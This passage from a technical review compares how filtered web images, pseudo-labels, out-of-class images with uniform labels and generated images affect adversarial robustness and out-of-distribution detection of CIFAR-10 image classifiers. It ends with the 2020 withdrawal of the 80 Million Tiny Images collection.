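| CIFAR-10 and Cheap-10 (Deng and colleagues) | 58.8% | 4.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 and filtered 80M-TI (Carmon and colleagues) | 62.5% | 8.4 points |

By this measure, a few hours of searching gave a little over half the benefit of the filtered set. The comparison is approximate because the two groups report different learning rates. The first version reports 59.4% for Cheap-10 and calls this very close to the result with filtered 80M-TI images, but three or four points is a large difference in this field. Deng and colleagues also do not mention removing near-duplicates of test images from Cheap-10.

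Adding Cheap-10 to CINIC-10, a set of 260,000 labeled images in the same ten classes, improved robust accuracy by only 2.6 points, from 54.9% to 57.5%. Extra images seem to help less when there are more labeled ones.

Cheap-10 also improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, unlike the mixtures that were mostly random images. This fits the estimate that well over half of Cheap-10's images are relevant.

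Cheap-10 is the best evidence among these experiments that search results can work without a filter. It does not show that any web images would work, because searches using specific phrases for common animals and vehicles return mostly relevant images. It also does not separate the harm caused by an unfamiliar style from the harm caused by irrelevant pictures. Training on a filtered version of Cheap-10 would have helped to separate them.

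### Shifting the style and keeping the class

To vary style alone, Deng and colleagues added random noise to SVHN's extra images. Every image still showed a digit, but more noise made it look less like the test images. They trained networks at four noise levels and attacked them with perturbations of up to 4/255.

The extra images helped less as the noise grew. According to the first version of the paper, they improved robust accuracy up to a noise level of σ = 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels per value. The final version omits that limit and reports only the shrinking benefit. The gradual decline agrees with the theory, in which a moderate shift is tolerable, but the experiment did not show a clear point at which shifted images become harmful.

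The noise probably changed the labels as well, because Deng and colleagues labeled the extra images with a network trained on clean digits, and such a network makes more mistakes on noisy ones. Uesato and colleagues' results suggest that a few more wrong labels would matter little, so most of the decline may be due to the shift itself. Keeping the pseudo-labels from the clean versions would have separated the two effects.

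Noise is also a poor substitute for the oddities of web images, such as drawings, unusual camera angles and multiple objects. These change the shapes in a picture, while noise is uniform across it and a network can learn to average it out.

In a related experiment, extra SVHN images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15 improved certified accuracy. This is a weaker test of tolerance than it appears, because stability training already adds noise of 0.25. The variances of independent noise add, so the total standard deviation rises only to about 0.29.

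### Newer methods

Later researchers have improved the training method and the choice of images, but the two most relevant studies do not vary the share of irrelevant images. Gowal and colleagues rebuilt the filtered 80M-TI set in 2020 and found that small changes to the procedure, such as using a different classifier for the pseudo-labels, markedly affected robustness. Networks trained on their set were more robust than those trained on Carmon and colleagues' original. This makes comparisons between papers less reliable, since two sets of "500,000 filtered images" can produce different robustness even with the same training method. It also suggests that the 2019 experiments somewhat understate how much a well-filtered set can improve robustness.

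In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) asked which extra images a network needs. Their best method groups images by the network's internal features and favors those between groups, near a decision boundary, while keeping some typical images. It reached nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra images and cut total training time by a factor of three to four.

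This seems to contradict the studies of labeled images in which easy examples were the better choice, but the mixture of boundary and typical images may explain part of the difference. The starting pool also matters. Ghosh and colleagues selected from images that already suited the task, such as generated images. In a raw web collection, many of the images between groups would fall there because they belong to none of the classes. The network can be as uncertain about a teapot as about a half-hidden frog, so the same rule might select the images that help least.

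## Full-scale benchmark runs: how many web images to add

Adding half a million filtered web images to the 50,000 labeled images of CIFAR-10 raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 7 or 8 percentage points. Three groups ran these experiments in 2019 and 2020, all with images from 80M-TI, but their results conflict on how many images to add. Increasing the number from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points in one group's experiments and lowered it by 4.4 points in another's.

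### How much the images add

All three groups used Wide ResNets, a family of networks that vary in depth (the number of layers) and width (a multiplier for the number of features per layer). The most common choice, with depth 28 and width 10, has about 36 million weights.

The cleanest estimate comes from Gowal and colleagues, who used plain adversarial training to train this network ten times without web images and ten times with the 500,000 that Carmon and colleagues had selected. With the web images, average robust accuracy against a strong combination of attacks from AutoAttack and MultiTargeted rose from 50.80% to 58.41%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93%. Robust accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point between runs, so chance cannot explain the 7.6-point gain.

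The runs with web images used batches of 1,024 images, while the others used batches of 128. Without web images, a batch size of 512 worked best and gave 51.68%, which reduces the gain to 6.7 points. The gain varied little with the network's depth and width. Gowal and colleagues tried twelve combinations, and web images added between 7.3 and 8.5 points. With TRADES instead of plain adversarial training, web images added 7.5 points.

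Carmon and colleagues had reported 62.5% accuracy under a PGD attack in 2019, using the same images and a network of the same size. The published TRADES network scored 55.4% under the same attack. Croce and Hein later retested both networks with AutoAttack, which is stronger, and got 59.53% and 53.08%. The lead shrank only from 7.1 to 6.5 points.

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with a much larger network (267 million weights), a smoother activation function and weight averaging. Weight averaging means testing the network with a running average of its weights instead of the final ones. The network reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without web images and 65.88% with them, a record that networks trained on generated images have since passed. With the same recipe, web images also raised accuracy under attack from 30.03% to 36.88% on CIFAR-100, and from 74.50% to 80.53% on CIFAR-10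 under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255.

Better training therefore improved robustness about as much as the web images did. The 57.20% network, which was trained without web images, beat Uesato and colleagues' best 2019 network, which was trained with 200,000 of them and scores 56.03% under AutoAttack.

### The four-point gain of Uesato and colleagues

Uesato and colleagues announced an improvement of about 4 points over TRADES. Their results under MultiTargeted, the strongest attack they used, show where it came from:

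| Method and depth | Web images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 layers | none | 84.92% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, 70 layers | 200,000 | 86.75% | 55.04% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46% | 56.30% |

At equal depth, the improvement is 0.77 points. The other 2.95 points appear only with deeper networks, and there is no equally deep network trained without web images for comparison. Depth may well have helped regardless of the data. When Gowal and colleagues increased depth from 28 to 46 layers at width 10, robust accuracy rose by 1.2 points without web images and by 1.0 points with them.

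The 0.77-point difference may understate the value of the web images, because the TRADES network had about 1.5 times as many weights, with a width of 10 compared with 8 for the network trained on web images.

The attack used during training probably matters more. Uesato and colleagues trained against an attack on the margin, the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. Gowal and colleagues later tested margin training in their setup with web images. Against a weak attack, margin training and the usual loss both reached 61.5%, but against the strong combination margin training reached 55.18% and the usual loss 58.41%. They saw this as gradient masking, in which a network's gradients make weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. The results of Uesato and colleagues fit this pattern, since their 34-layer network lost 8.8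 points between the 20-step attack and MultiTargeted, while TRADES lost 4.5.

A fairer baseline may be their own version of plain adversarial training, which used the same margin attack and depth and reached 47.10% under MultiTargeted. UAT++ reached 53.35%, a gain of 6.3 points. Gowal and colleagues found a similar gain for margin training, 6.4 points, from 48.79% to 55.18%. The agreement is partly luck, because UAT++ adds a stability term that the plain version lacks, and this term probably accounts for some of the 6.3 points. Training UAT++ on CIFAR-10 alone would have separated the effect of this term from that of the added images, but the paper has no such run.

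### Three experiments on the number of images

Two groups varied the number of web images by moving the cutoff in a ranked list. For the results below, Uesato and colleagues measured robust accuracy with MultiTargeted, and Gowal and colleagues used the combined attack.

| Web images | Uesato: clean | Uesato: robust | Gowal: clean | Gowal: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% | – | – |
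| 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1 million | – | – | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Gowal and colleagues call the step from 500,000 to 1 million images detrimental, but the drop is only 0.23 points. If single runs vary by a quarter of a point, the difference between two of them typically varies by about 0.35 points. Their results therefore show a plateau rather than a decline.

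The 500,000 images they selected gave 0.7 points more than Carmon and colleagues' images with the standard network, and 0.8 more with the largest one. They describe ranking the images with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, using neither search words nor a class for everything else, so one would expect a worse set. They say they removed "duplicates" of test images by the same process as Carmon and colleagues. If that process removed only exact copies, near-duplicates of test images left in the set could explain the whole difference.

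Moving the cutoff to include more images also brings in less typical ones. To vary only the number of images, Carmon and colleagues drew smaller sets at random from their 500,000 images, which keeps the relevant fraction the same. With 100,000 images they got about half the gain of the full set, and each doubling of the set helped less than the one before. They concluded that the benefit probably levels off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, and that larger networks and longer training would raise that number. They did not test larger sets.

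With only 40,000 web images, their network did worse than TRADES. The training settings are a more likely cause than any harm from adding a few web images. The researchers kept these settings fixed, so the network went through the 40,000 images about 125 times, compared with ten times for the full set. The same settings had already caused severe overfitting without any web images, and the published TRADES network was not trained with them.

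### Why 500,000 images hurt one group

The sharp drop at 500,000 images is the only sign in these experiments that a larger filtered set can substantially hurt results. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to a larger number of images from outside the CIFAR-10 distribution, but their own figures make it doubtful that this is the whole explanation.

As the number of added images grew from 200,000 to 500,000, natural error (images misclassified without an attack) rose from 14.2% to 21.7%, while boundary error (images misclassified only under attack) fell from 32.5% to 29.4%. The entire loss in robust accuracy therefore came from ordinary misclassification. In the experiment of Gowal and colleagues, clean accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 91.0% at every size.

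Loose filtering may partly explain why robust accuracy ended up 3.6 points below TRADES with the largest set of Uesato and colleagues, but poor images alone should not lower it that much. Uesato and colleagues kept a quarter of their candidate images for this set, while the other two groups kept about 1% or less of theirs. Yet even 500,000 random web images did not push the small network of Carmon and colleagues below its robust accuracy without extra images, and the set of Uesato and colleagues must have been far more relevant than random images.

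The repeated images in the largest set seem unlikely to have caused the 7.5-point drop in clean accuracy. They affect only the classes that ran short of images, and training passes over every image many times anyway.

Web images had half of the total weight in the loss in all of these experiments, although batch composition differed. Uesato and colleagues used 4,096 web images and 512 labeled ones per batch, but averaged the loss separately over the two groups, so each group had equal weight. The other experiments used equal numbers of web and labeled images.

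It is also unlikely that the network was trained too little. They reduced the learning rate for the last time after 22,000 steps, by which point the network had gone through the 500,000 web images about 180 times. By comparison, a complete training run had about 20 such passes in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues and 10 in those of Carmon and colleagues.

The remaining possible causes are the network and the loss. Uesato and colleagues found that with the larger sets their networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images, which indicates underfitting rather than the more usual overfitting. A network of depth 34 and width 8 has only about a fifth fewer weights than one of depth 28 and width 10, and the small network of Carmon and colleagues, with less than a tenth as many weights, still benefited from 500,000 filtered images. Limited capacity is therefore a plausible cause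 only in combination with a demanding loss. UAT++ gives its stability term a weight of 5, and Uesato and colleagues found that this term regularizes strongly. Gowal and colleagues used only the pseudo-label term and saw no drop. A network that cannot satisfy both terms on a large, varied set may become more stable but less accurate, which is the pattern in the error figures.

This explanation is an inference. The drop could also come from a single bad run, since Uesato and colleagues report one result per setting and no measure of variation. They trained their deeper networks only on the 200,000 images. Training the 106-layer network on the larger set would test whether limited capacity caused the drop. Training the network of Gowal and colleagues on the larger set, which is public, would show whether the images caused it. Until someone runs these experiments, the drop is weak evidence that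 500,000 images are too many.

### How much weight to give web images

Giving web images less weight is the natural precaution against irrelevant pictures and wrong labels. If a share s of each batch comes from m web images and the rest from the 50,000 labeled ones, the weight of one web image relative to one labeled image is

$$w=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{50{,}000}{m}$$

Equal halves and 500,000 web images give w = 0.1. Carmon and colleagues used this value for CIFAR-10 but set w to 1 for SVHN, where every extra image was relevant. Gowal and colleagues varied the share, using the 500,000 images of Carmon and colleagues:

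| Share of web images in a batch | Relative weight w | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50.8% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 51.8% |
| 30% | 0.04 | 56.6% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 58.4% |
| 60% | 0.15 | 59.0% |
| 70% | 0.23 | 59.4% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 59.1% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 58.1% |

The best ratio of labeled to web images was 3:7, which improved accuracy by 0.95 points over an equal split. The exact ratio matters little, as accuracy stays within 0.4 points for web shares from 60% to 80%. Too low a share hurts accuracy more than too high a share. Accuracy is 2.8 points below the best result with a share of 30%, but only 1.3 points below with 90%, where a web image counts almost as much as a labeled one. Strongly down-weighting the web images therefore loses much of their benefit if the set is well filtered. A set with many irrelevant images might need a lower share, but none of the three groups varied share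 and relevance together.

The share of web images used in training may also affect the comparison of set sizes. With equal halves, each image in a set of 1 million gets half the weight and half the training passes of an image in a set of 500,000. Gowal and colleagues found that a 3:7 ratio improved the result for 1 million images by 1.32 points, to about 60.2%, and they suggest that larger sets allow larger gains. But they did not try this ratio on their own set of 500,000. If that set had gained 0.95 points, as the older set did, it would have reached 60.1%, and the plateau would remain.

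Training length matters more than either choice. Gowal and colleagues measured it in epochs, each equal to 50,000 training images of either kind:

| Epochs | Without web images | With web images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.9% | 53.2% | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 50.8% | 57.4% | 6.6 points |
| 400 | 50.2% | 58.4% | 8.3 points |
| 800 | – | 57.0% | – |

Someone who adds web images without training for longer may miss more than half of the benefit and wrongly blame the images. Training for too long also gives worse results, even though these runs kept the best version of the network.

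Two other remedies helped little or not at all. Uesato and colleagues gained only slightly from passing labeled and web images through the network separately. In their experiments with few labels and small batches, they merged the two groups, probably because this gave more reliable statistics for batch normalization. Gowal and colleagues softened the pseudo-labels to allow for labeling errors. All five settings they tested scored 0.3 to 0.8 points below the 58.41% average for hard labels, which fits the earlier finding that wrong labels are not the main problem.

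### Pre-training on labeled ImageNet images

Curated, labeled images from another task are an alternative to web images. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a version of ImageNet with smaller images, then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for five epochs at a low learning rate. This method raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.2 on CIFAR-100.

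These gains look larger than those from web images, but the baseline was weaker. The CIFAR-10 result was 57.4%, so the comparison appears to be with the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues, whose network had no early stopping. The AutoAttack scores of Croce and Hein put the methods on a common scale:

| Training | Extra images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training (2017) | none | 44.04% |
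| TRADES | none | 53.08% |
| Pre-training | ImageNet, labeled | 54.92% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 200,000 from the web | 56.03% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 from the web | 59.53% |

Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% from plain adversarial training with early stopping. Pre-training adds about 4 points to that, while filtered web images gave them 7.6 points without any new human labels. This favors web images for CIFAR-10, though those images came from a source unusually close to the test set, unlike ImageNet.

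Hendrycks and colleagues also removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 before pre-training, and robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. They concluded that the benefit does not depend on seeing related images and that more natural images of any kind improve robustness. With a stronger baseline, the benefit of pre-training shrinks to 4 points, so the loss is about a quarter of the benefit instead of a tenth, which still leaves most of it.

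Random images from 80M-TI, by contrast, gave almost no benefit in robust self-training. One likely reason is that a picture of a teapot is labeled correctly in pre-training, so the network can learn stable features from it.

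## Using out-of-class images as examples of no class

Robust self-training assigns one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels to a picture of a teapot, and filtering discards the picture. A trainer can instead use it as an example of no class by training the network to assign it equal probability for every class, even under attack. This usually adds one to three points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, much less than images of the right classes add. It helps more with recognizing inputs that belong to no class.

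### A label that favors no class

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, call their version out-of-distribution data augmented training, or OAT. Every out-of-class image gets the uniform label u, which assigns a probability of 1/c to each of the c classes. The network trains on labeled and out-of-class images together:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x_o}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x_o+\delta,u)\Big]$$

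Here x_o is an out-of-class image, and κ sets how much these images count. With a uniform label, the loss on an image is

$$L=-\frac1c\sum_{k=1}^{c}\log p_k$$

The loss against the uniform label is lowest when every class has probability 1/c. The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from uniform, and training then moves the prediction back toward it. Unlike a label-free stability term, this loss also specifies what the prediction should be.

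For CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues trained an eleven-class filter like that of Carmon and colleagues, but kept the million 80M-TI images that it most confidently assigned to the eleventh class, which covers everything outside CIFAR-10's ten classes. These images made up half of each batch, with κ = 1. Batch size and number of steps were the same as for the networks without extra images, so the OAT networks trained on each labeled image half as often.

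### Why uniform labels might help

The theory behind OAT divides an image's features into two kinds. A robust feature, such as the shape of a cat's ear, is hard for an attacker to change. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, carries some information about the class, but a small perturbation can reverse it. In a two-class model, a labeled image of class y = ±1 has one robust feature with mean y and many non-robust ones with mean ηy. An out-of-class image has no shape like the cat's ear, so its robust feature has mean zero. Its faint textures still happen to point toward one of the classes, q = ±1, so its non-robust features have mean ηq.

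The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability p for class +1. On an out-of-class image, where the target is ½, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight w_k of feature z_k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,z_k$$

Suppose the classifier relies on the non-robust features and they point toward +1. Then p is above ½, and the attacker can raise the loss by pushing each of these features further in the same direction, by some amount τ. If they point toward −1, both factors change sign. Their product is positive either way, and when p is close to 0 or 1 it averages

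$$\tfrac12(\eta+\tau)$$

Gradient descent subtracts this amount, so the weights on non-robust features shrink toward zero. The weight on the robust feature stays at zero if it starts there. If it is positive, it shrinks too, but its gradient is only τ/2. Training on the labeled images has to increase it again, so κ must not be too large.

The model assumes that out-of-class images have the same non-robust features as labeled ones, and it holds the network's feature detectors fixed. It also leaves out the shortage of images that OAT is meant to relieve. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a similar model, adversarial training on labeled images alone already gives non-robust features zero weight. Out-of-class images can therefore help only because, in practice, there are too few labeled images for adversarial training to do this alone, and the theory doesn't quantify the benefit.

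### How much of the gain survives a strong attack

Lee and colleagues tested OAT at a perturbation limit of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes of ImageNet, for which images from the other 990 classes served as out-of-class images:

| Task and base method | AutoAttack, without OAT | AutoAttack, with OAT | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 48.29% | 49.98% | 1.7 points | 6.9 points |
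| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 52.83% | 54.63% | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 22.76% | 25.36% | 2.6 points | 5.4 points |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 26.91% | 27.83% | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes, plain adversarial training | 48.34% | 53.83% | 5.5 points | 10.3 points |

With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, three quarters of the gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under PGD therefore comes from images that the network still misclassifies under some perturbation that PGD fails to find. The attack's loss seems to matter more than its number of steps. Under a 100-step CW attack, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong classes, the gain is only 1.6 points, close to the gain under AutoAttack.

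When Lee and colleagues raised κ from 1 to 5, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 57.5% to 59.5% under a 20-step PGD attack but fell from 52.7% to 51.2% under a 20-step CW attack. PGD is therefore a poor guide for choosing κ. Accuracy under the CW attack was 51.1% without any out-of-class images, so tuning κ with PGD would lose nearly all of the real gain. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two attacks give different results because out-of-class images contain few of the features that CW attacks exploit. Another possible reason is that training for low confidence changes the usual loss in a way that misleads PGD.

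Even the gain of 1.7 points should be treated with some caution. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.8% on CIFAR-10 with well-tuned plain adversarial training and no extra images, more than OAT reached from its weaker baseline. Lee and colleagues reached 49.05% under AutoAttack with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. That improvement is nearly half of OAT's gain and required no new images. The result with TRADES is better evidence, because its baseline is close to the 53.08% that Croce and Hein measured for the published network.

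The gain on the ImageNet subset is three times as large, perhaps because that task has only 9,894 labeled images. Its ten classes are also easy to tell apart. When the ten classes were dog breeds instead, OAT raised accuracy under the CW attack from 14.8% to 17.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 53.6% to 48.2%.

### House numbers, cartoons and scenes

If faint textures are common to all kinds of images, almost any collection should work. Lee and colleagues tested three sets of out-of-class images for CIFAR-10: house numbers from SVHN, cartoon characters from *The Simpsons* and product photographs of clothes. Each added about three points of accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 0.6 to 1.1 points under the CW attack. Clothes on plain backgrounds helped least. For the ten ImageNet classes, photographs of places added 7.3 points under the CW attack, and computer-rendered objects added 4.9.

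Lee and Lee (2022) repeated such a comparison under AutoAttack in *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*. Their extra images came from labeled collections, so they could train on each collection either with uniform labels or with its own labels and a separate output layer. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.5% without extra images.

| Extra images | With their own labels | With uniform labels |
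|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other classes) | 48.5% | 49.9% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Images of house numbers did not help at all under this attack, so the claim that almost any images help rests mainly on the PGD results. CIFAR-100 gave the largest gain with uniform labels, although it has only 50,000 images. Its images come from the same web collection as CIFAR-10's, so similarity in style evidently matters even when the classes are wrong. For ImageNet, correct labels gave only half a point more than uniform ones, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing what the images show.

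Forcing CIFAR-10 labels onto the same collections lowered robust accuracy. A TRADES network reached 53.9% without extra images, 52.8% with pseudo-labeled scenes, and 50.8% with pseudo-labeled CIFAR-100 images. Random web images did no such harm in Carmon and colleagues' small network, but Lee and Lee used a much larger one. Another difference is that CIFAR-100 contains wolves and buses, which a CIFAR-10 classifier probably mislabels consistently as dogs and trucks. Because the images match CIFAR-10 in style, the harm must come mainly from the wrong classes.

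### Adding out-of-class images to pseudo-labeled ones

A trainer can give pseudo-labels to the relevant images and uniform labels to the rest. Lee and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with the filtered images of Carmon and colleagues. Out-of-class images raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by 5.2 points with 5,000 pseudo-labeled images and by 3.2 points with 500,000.

Adding out-of-class images to the full robust self-training method improved accuracy by about 1.6 points under three versions of PGD but only 0.15 points under AutoAttack, from 60.09% to 60.24%. The AutoAttack difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it is not evidence of a gain. For CIFAR-10, at least, out-of-class images seem useful as a substitute for relevant images but not as an addition to them.

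### Sorting the images during training

OAT needs someone to separate the out-of-class images beforehand. In Lee and Lee's method, BiaMAT, the network separates them during training. It first trains on the labeled task alone for a few epochs. After that, an extra image gets a uniform label if the network's confidence on it is below a threshold, which in the main experiments is 55% of the network's average confidence on the labeled images. Otherwise the image keeps its own label, which the network learns through a separate output layer. The network sorts every batch afresh, so an image can change groups during training.

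With TRADES on CIFAR-10, BiaMAT raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.9% to 55.5% with CIFAR-100, 55.2% with scenes and 56.6% with ImageNet. House numbers again made no difference. Mixing sources could lower accuracy. With plain adversarial training, ImageNet alone gave 50.8%, but ImageNet and scenes together gave 49.6%. The extra images had a fixed share of each batch, so adding scenes left room for fewer of the more useful ImageNet images.

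Robust self-training reached 55.6% with the 500,000 ImageNet images that a CIFAR-10 classifier ranked highest, and BiaMAT beat that result. The comparison favors BiaMAT because it used ImageNet's human labels. Uncurated web images have no such labels, so BiaMAT would need pseudo-labels for the images above the threshold.

Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, built a method of this type for ordinary, non-adversarial training. They started from almost all of 80M-TI, where they estimate that irrelevant images outnumber relevant ones by about a hundred to one. They trained their first network on CIFAR-10 images with their class labels and on every web image with a uniform label, including those that show cats or ships.

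That sounds self-defeating, but they prove that with unlimited data it doesn't change which class the best possible classifier chooses. It only lowers the confidence. Let p(k|x) be the true probability of class k for image x, and let r be the density of web images around x as a share of the density of labeled and web images together. If each later network trains on its predecessor's predictions for the web images, the best possible prediction after t such rounds is

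$$\hat p_t(k\mid x)=p(k\mid x)+r^{\,t+1}\Big(\frac1K-p(k\mid x)\Big)$$

where K is the number of classes. Take an image that has a 90% chance of being a frog. If labeled and web images are equally dense around it, r is ½, and the first network gives "frog" a probability of 50%. Three rounds later, it is 85%. If web images are 99 times as dense, the probability starts at 11% and has only reached 13% after three rounds. Confidence therefore returns much faster in regions where labeled images are common.

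The practical method is more cautious than this formula. In each of three rounds it does the following:

1. Rescale the current network's confidence so that it matches its accuracy on labeled images.
2. For each class, accept only web images above a strict confidence threshold. For CIFAR-10, at most 0.2% of the images in a set known to be irrelevant may pass it.
3. Give the accepted images the network's predicted probabilities as labels. Give the others the average of those probabilities and the uniform label.
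4. Train the next network on all the images.

The thresholds let each class stop at a different point, which the equal quotas of 2019 did not allow. In the third round, about 332,000 web images passed the threshold for cars but only 17,000 for deer and 12,000 for frogs. This supports the suspicion that 80M-TI does not hold 50,000 recognizable frogs. (Augustin and Hein still repeated images from rare classes to keep the classes balanced.)

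The error of a standard 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.19% in the first network to 1.88% in the last. With ordinary self-training, the error fell from 3.89% to 3.14% in one round, then rose to 3.54% as mistakes accumulated, and the network began to classify people as dogs or horses. The same kind of network trained on the 500,000 images of Carmon and colleagues had an error of 3.18%. In another test, Augustin and Hein mixed 521,000 SVHN digits into the 79 million web images. Their method recovered 502,000 of the digits, and its final error was slightly lower than with self-training on the digits alone (1.36% against 1.52%).

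These results concern clean accuracy, so they show that a network can sort a pool of mostly irrelevant images, but not that the sorted images improve robust accuracy. Using the accepted images for robust self-training would test this directly. The sorting also depended on human selection, because the thresholds came from labeled validation images and from CIFAR-100 with its buses and pickup trucks removed.

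More recent work on unsorted images mostly aims to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Medix* (2025) treats a pool of "wild" images, such as those a deployed system encounters, as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}+\pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here π is the share of images from outside the task's distribution, so 1 − π corresponds to the relevant fraction. The method trains a detector and a classifier together on labeled images and this mixture. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, instead first separates likely outliers from the wild images and then trains a detector on them. Either kind of detector might replace the eleven-class filter in OAT, but better detection would not by itself show that a network resists attacks on images from the task's distribution.

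### Resisting attacks and recognizing unfamiliar images

Robust accuracy is measured only on images of the task's own classes. Detection means recognizing images that belong to none of them. A classifier trained to recognize cats but not teapots, for example, should be less confident on a teapot than on a cat. Detection is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a random image from the task's classes gets a higher confidence score than a random image from outside them, so guessing gives 50%. An attacker can lower the AUC by altering images of teapots until the classifier becomes confident about them.

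Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measured both abilities. Their method, RATIO, has almost the same loss as OAT but uses an ℓ2 limit. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, which trains on uniform labels without attacks, and with ACET, which attacks only the out-of-class images. All three methods used out-of-class images from 80M-TI. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and AUC both without an attack on the unfamiliar images and with one at a limit of 1.0.

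| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUC | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| RATIO | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Outlier exposure has the best detection AUC without an attack but zero robust accuracy, so good detection does not imply resistance to attacks. Compared with adversarial training, RATIO improves AUC under attack by 26 points but robust accuracy by only 2.9. Gowal and colleagues gained about 6 points of robust accuracy from pseudo-labeled web images at nearly the same perturbation limit, though with a much larger network. RATIO raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.3 on SVHN, whose digits look nothing like web photographs.

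Most surprisingly, the ACET network withstood attacks on more than half of the test images, even though it never trained on an attacked picture of a CIFAR-10 class. Stability around irrelevant images therefore carries over to relevant ones. The gain in OAT and RATIO is probably small because adversarial training on the labeled images already provides most of this stability.

Augustin and colleagues also observed that RATIO was most robust at the end of training, while plain adversarial training peaked earlier and then overfitted. Out-of-class images may help by giving the network more images to learn stable predictions from. When they doubled the perturbation limit at test time to 1.0, RATIO's lead over adversarial training grew from 2.9 to 5.9 points. This fits the explanation, because RATIO had used the larger limit when training on out-of-class images.

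Later methods have concentrated on detection. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) point out that an attacker can also make a familiar image look unfamiliar, which could, for example, cause a system to reject a valid traffic sign. ACET does not train against such attacks. HALO adapts the TRADES loss to attacks in both directions. Averaged over several datasets, its AUC was 3.2 points higher than the next best method's without an attack and 7.1 points higher under attack.

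Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use no out-of-class images for training. Their detector, ROSS, adds random noise to many copies of an input and records an existing network's confidence score for each. It uses the median score and how widely the scores vary, since scores tend to vary more on unfamiliar images. Stability raises the final score only if the median is above a threshold that 95% of familiar validation images pass, because some very unfamiliar images get steady but low scores. Stoica and colleagues report AUC gains of up to 40 points over earlier methods under attack. ROSS does not retrain the classifier or change the class it predicts, so robust accuracy stays the same.

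## Generated images in place of web images

The creators of 80M-TI withdrew it in 2020, so researchers no longer have their consent to repeat much of the work on web images for CIFAR-10. The main replacement is images from generative models, which learn from a set of images to produce new, similar ones. By 2023, half a million generated images gave about as much robust accuracy as half a million filtered web images, and larger generated sets gave considerably more.

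### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined how large image collections treat the people in them in *Large image datasets*. They found racial slurs and other abusive words among the categories of 80M-TI, each with the images that a search engine had returned for it. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* mentions nearly 2,000 images under one racial slur, labels such as "child molester", and photographs taken up women's skirts without consent.

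Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, who had built the collection, took it offline around the end of June 2020 and apologized. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed an automated procedure that relied on nouns from WordNet. They also asked others to stop using the collection and delete their copies, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*.

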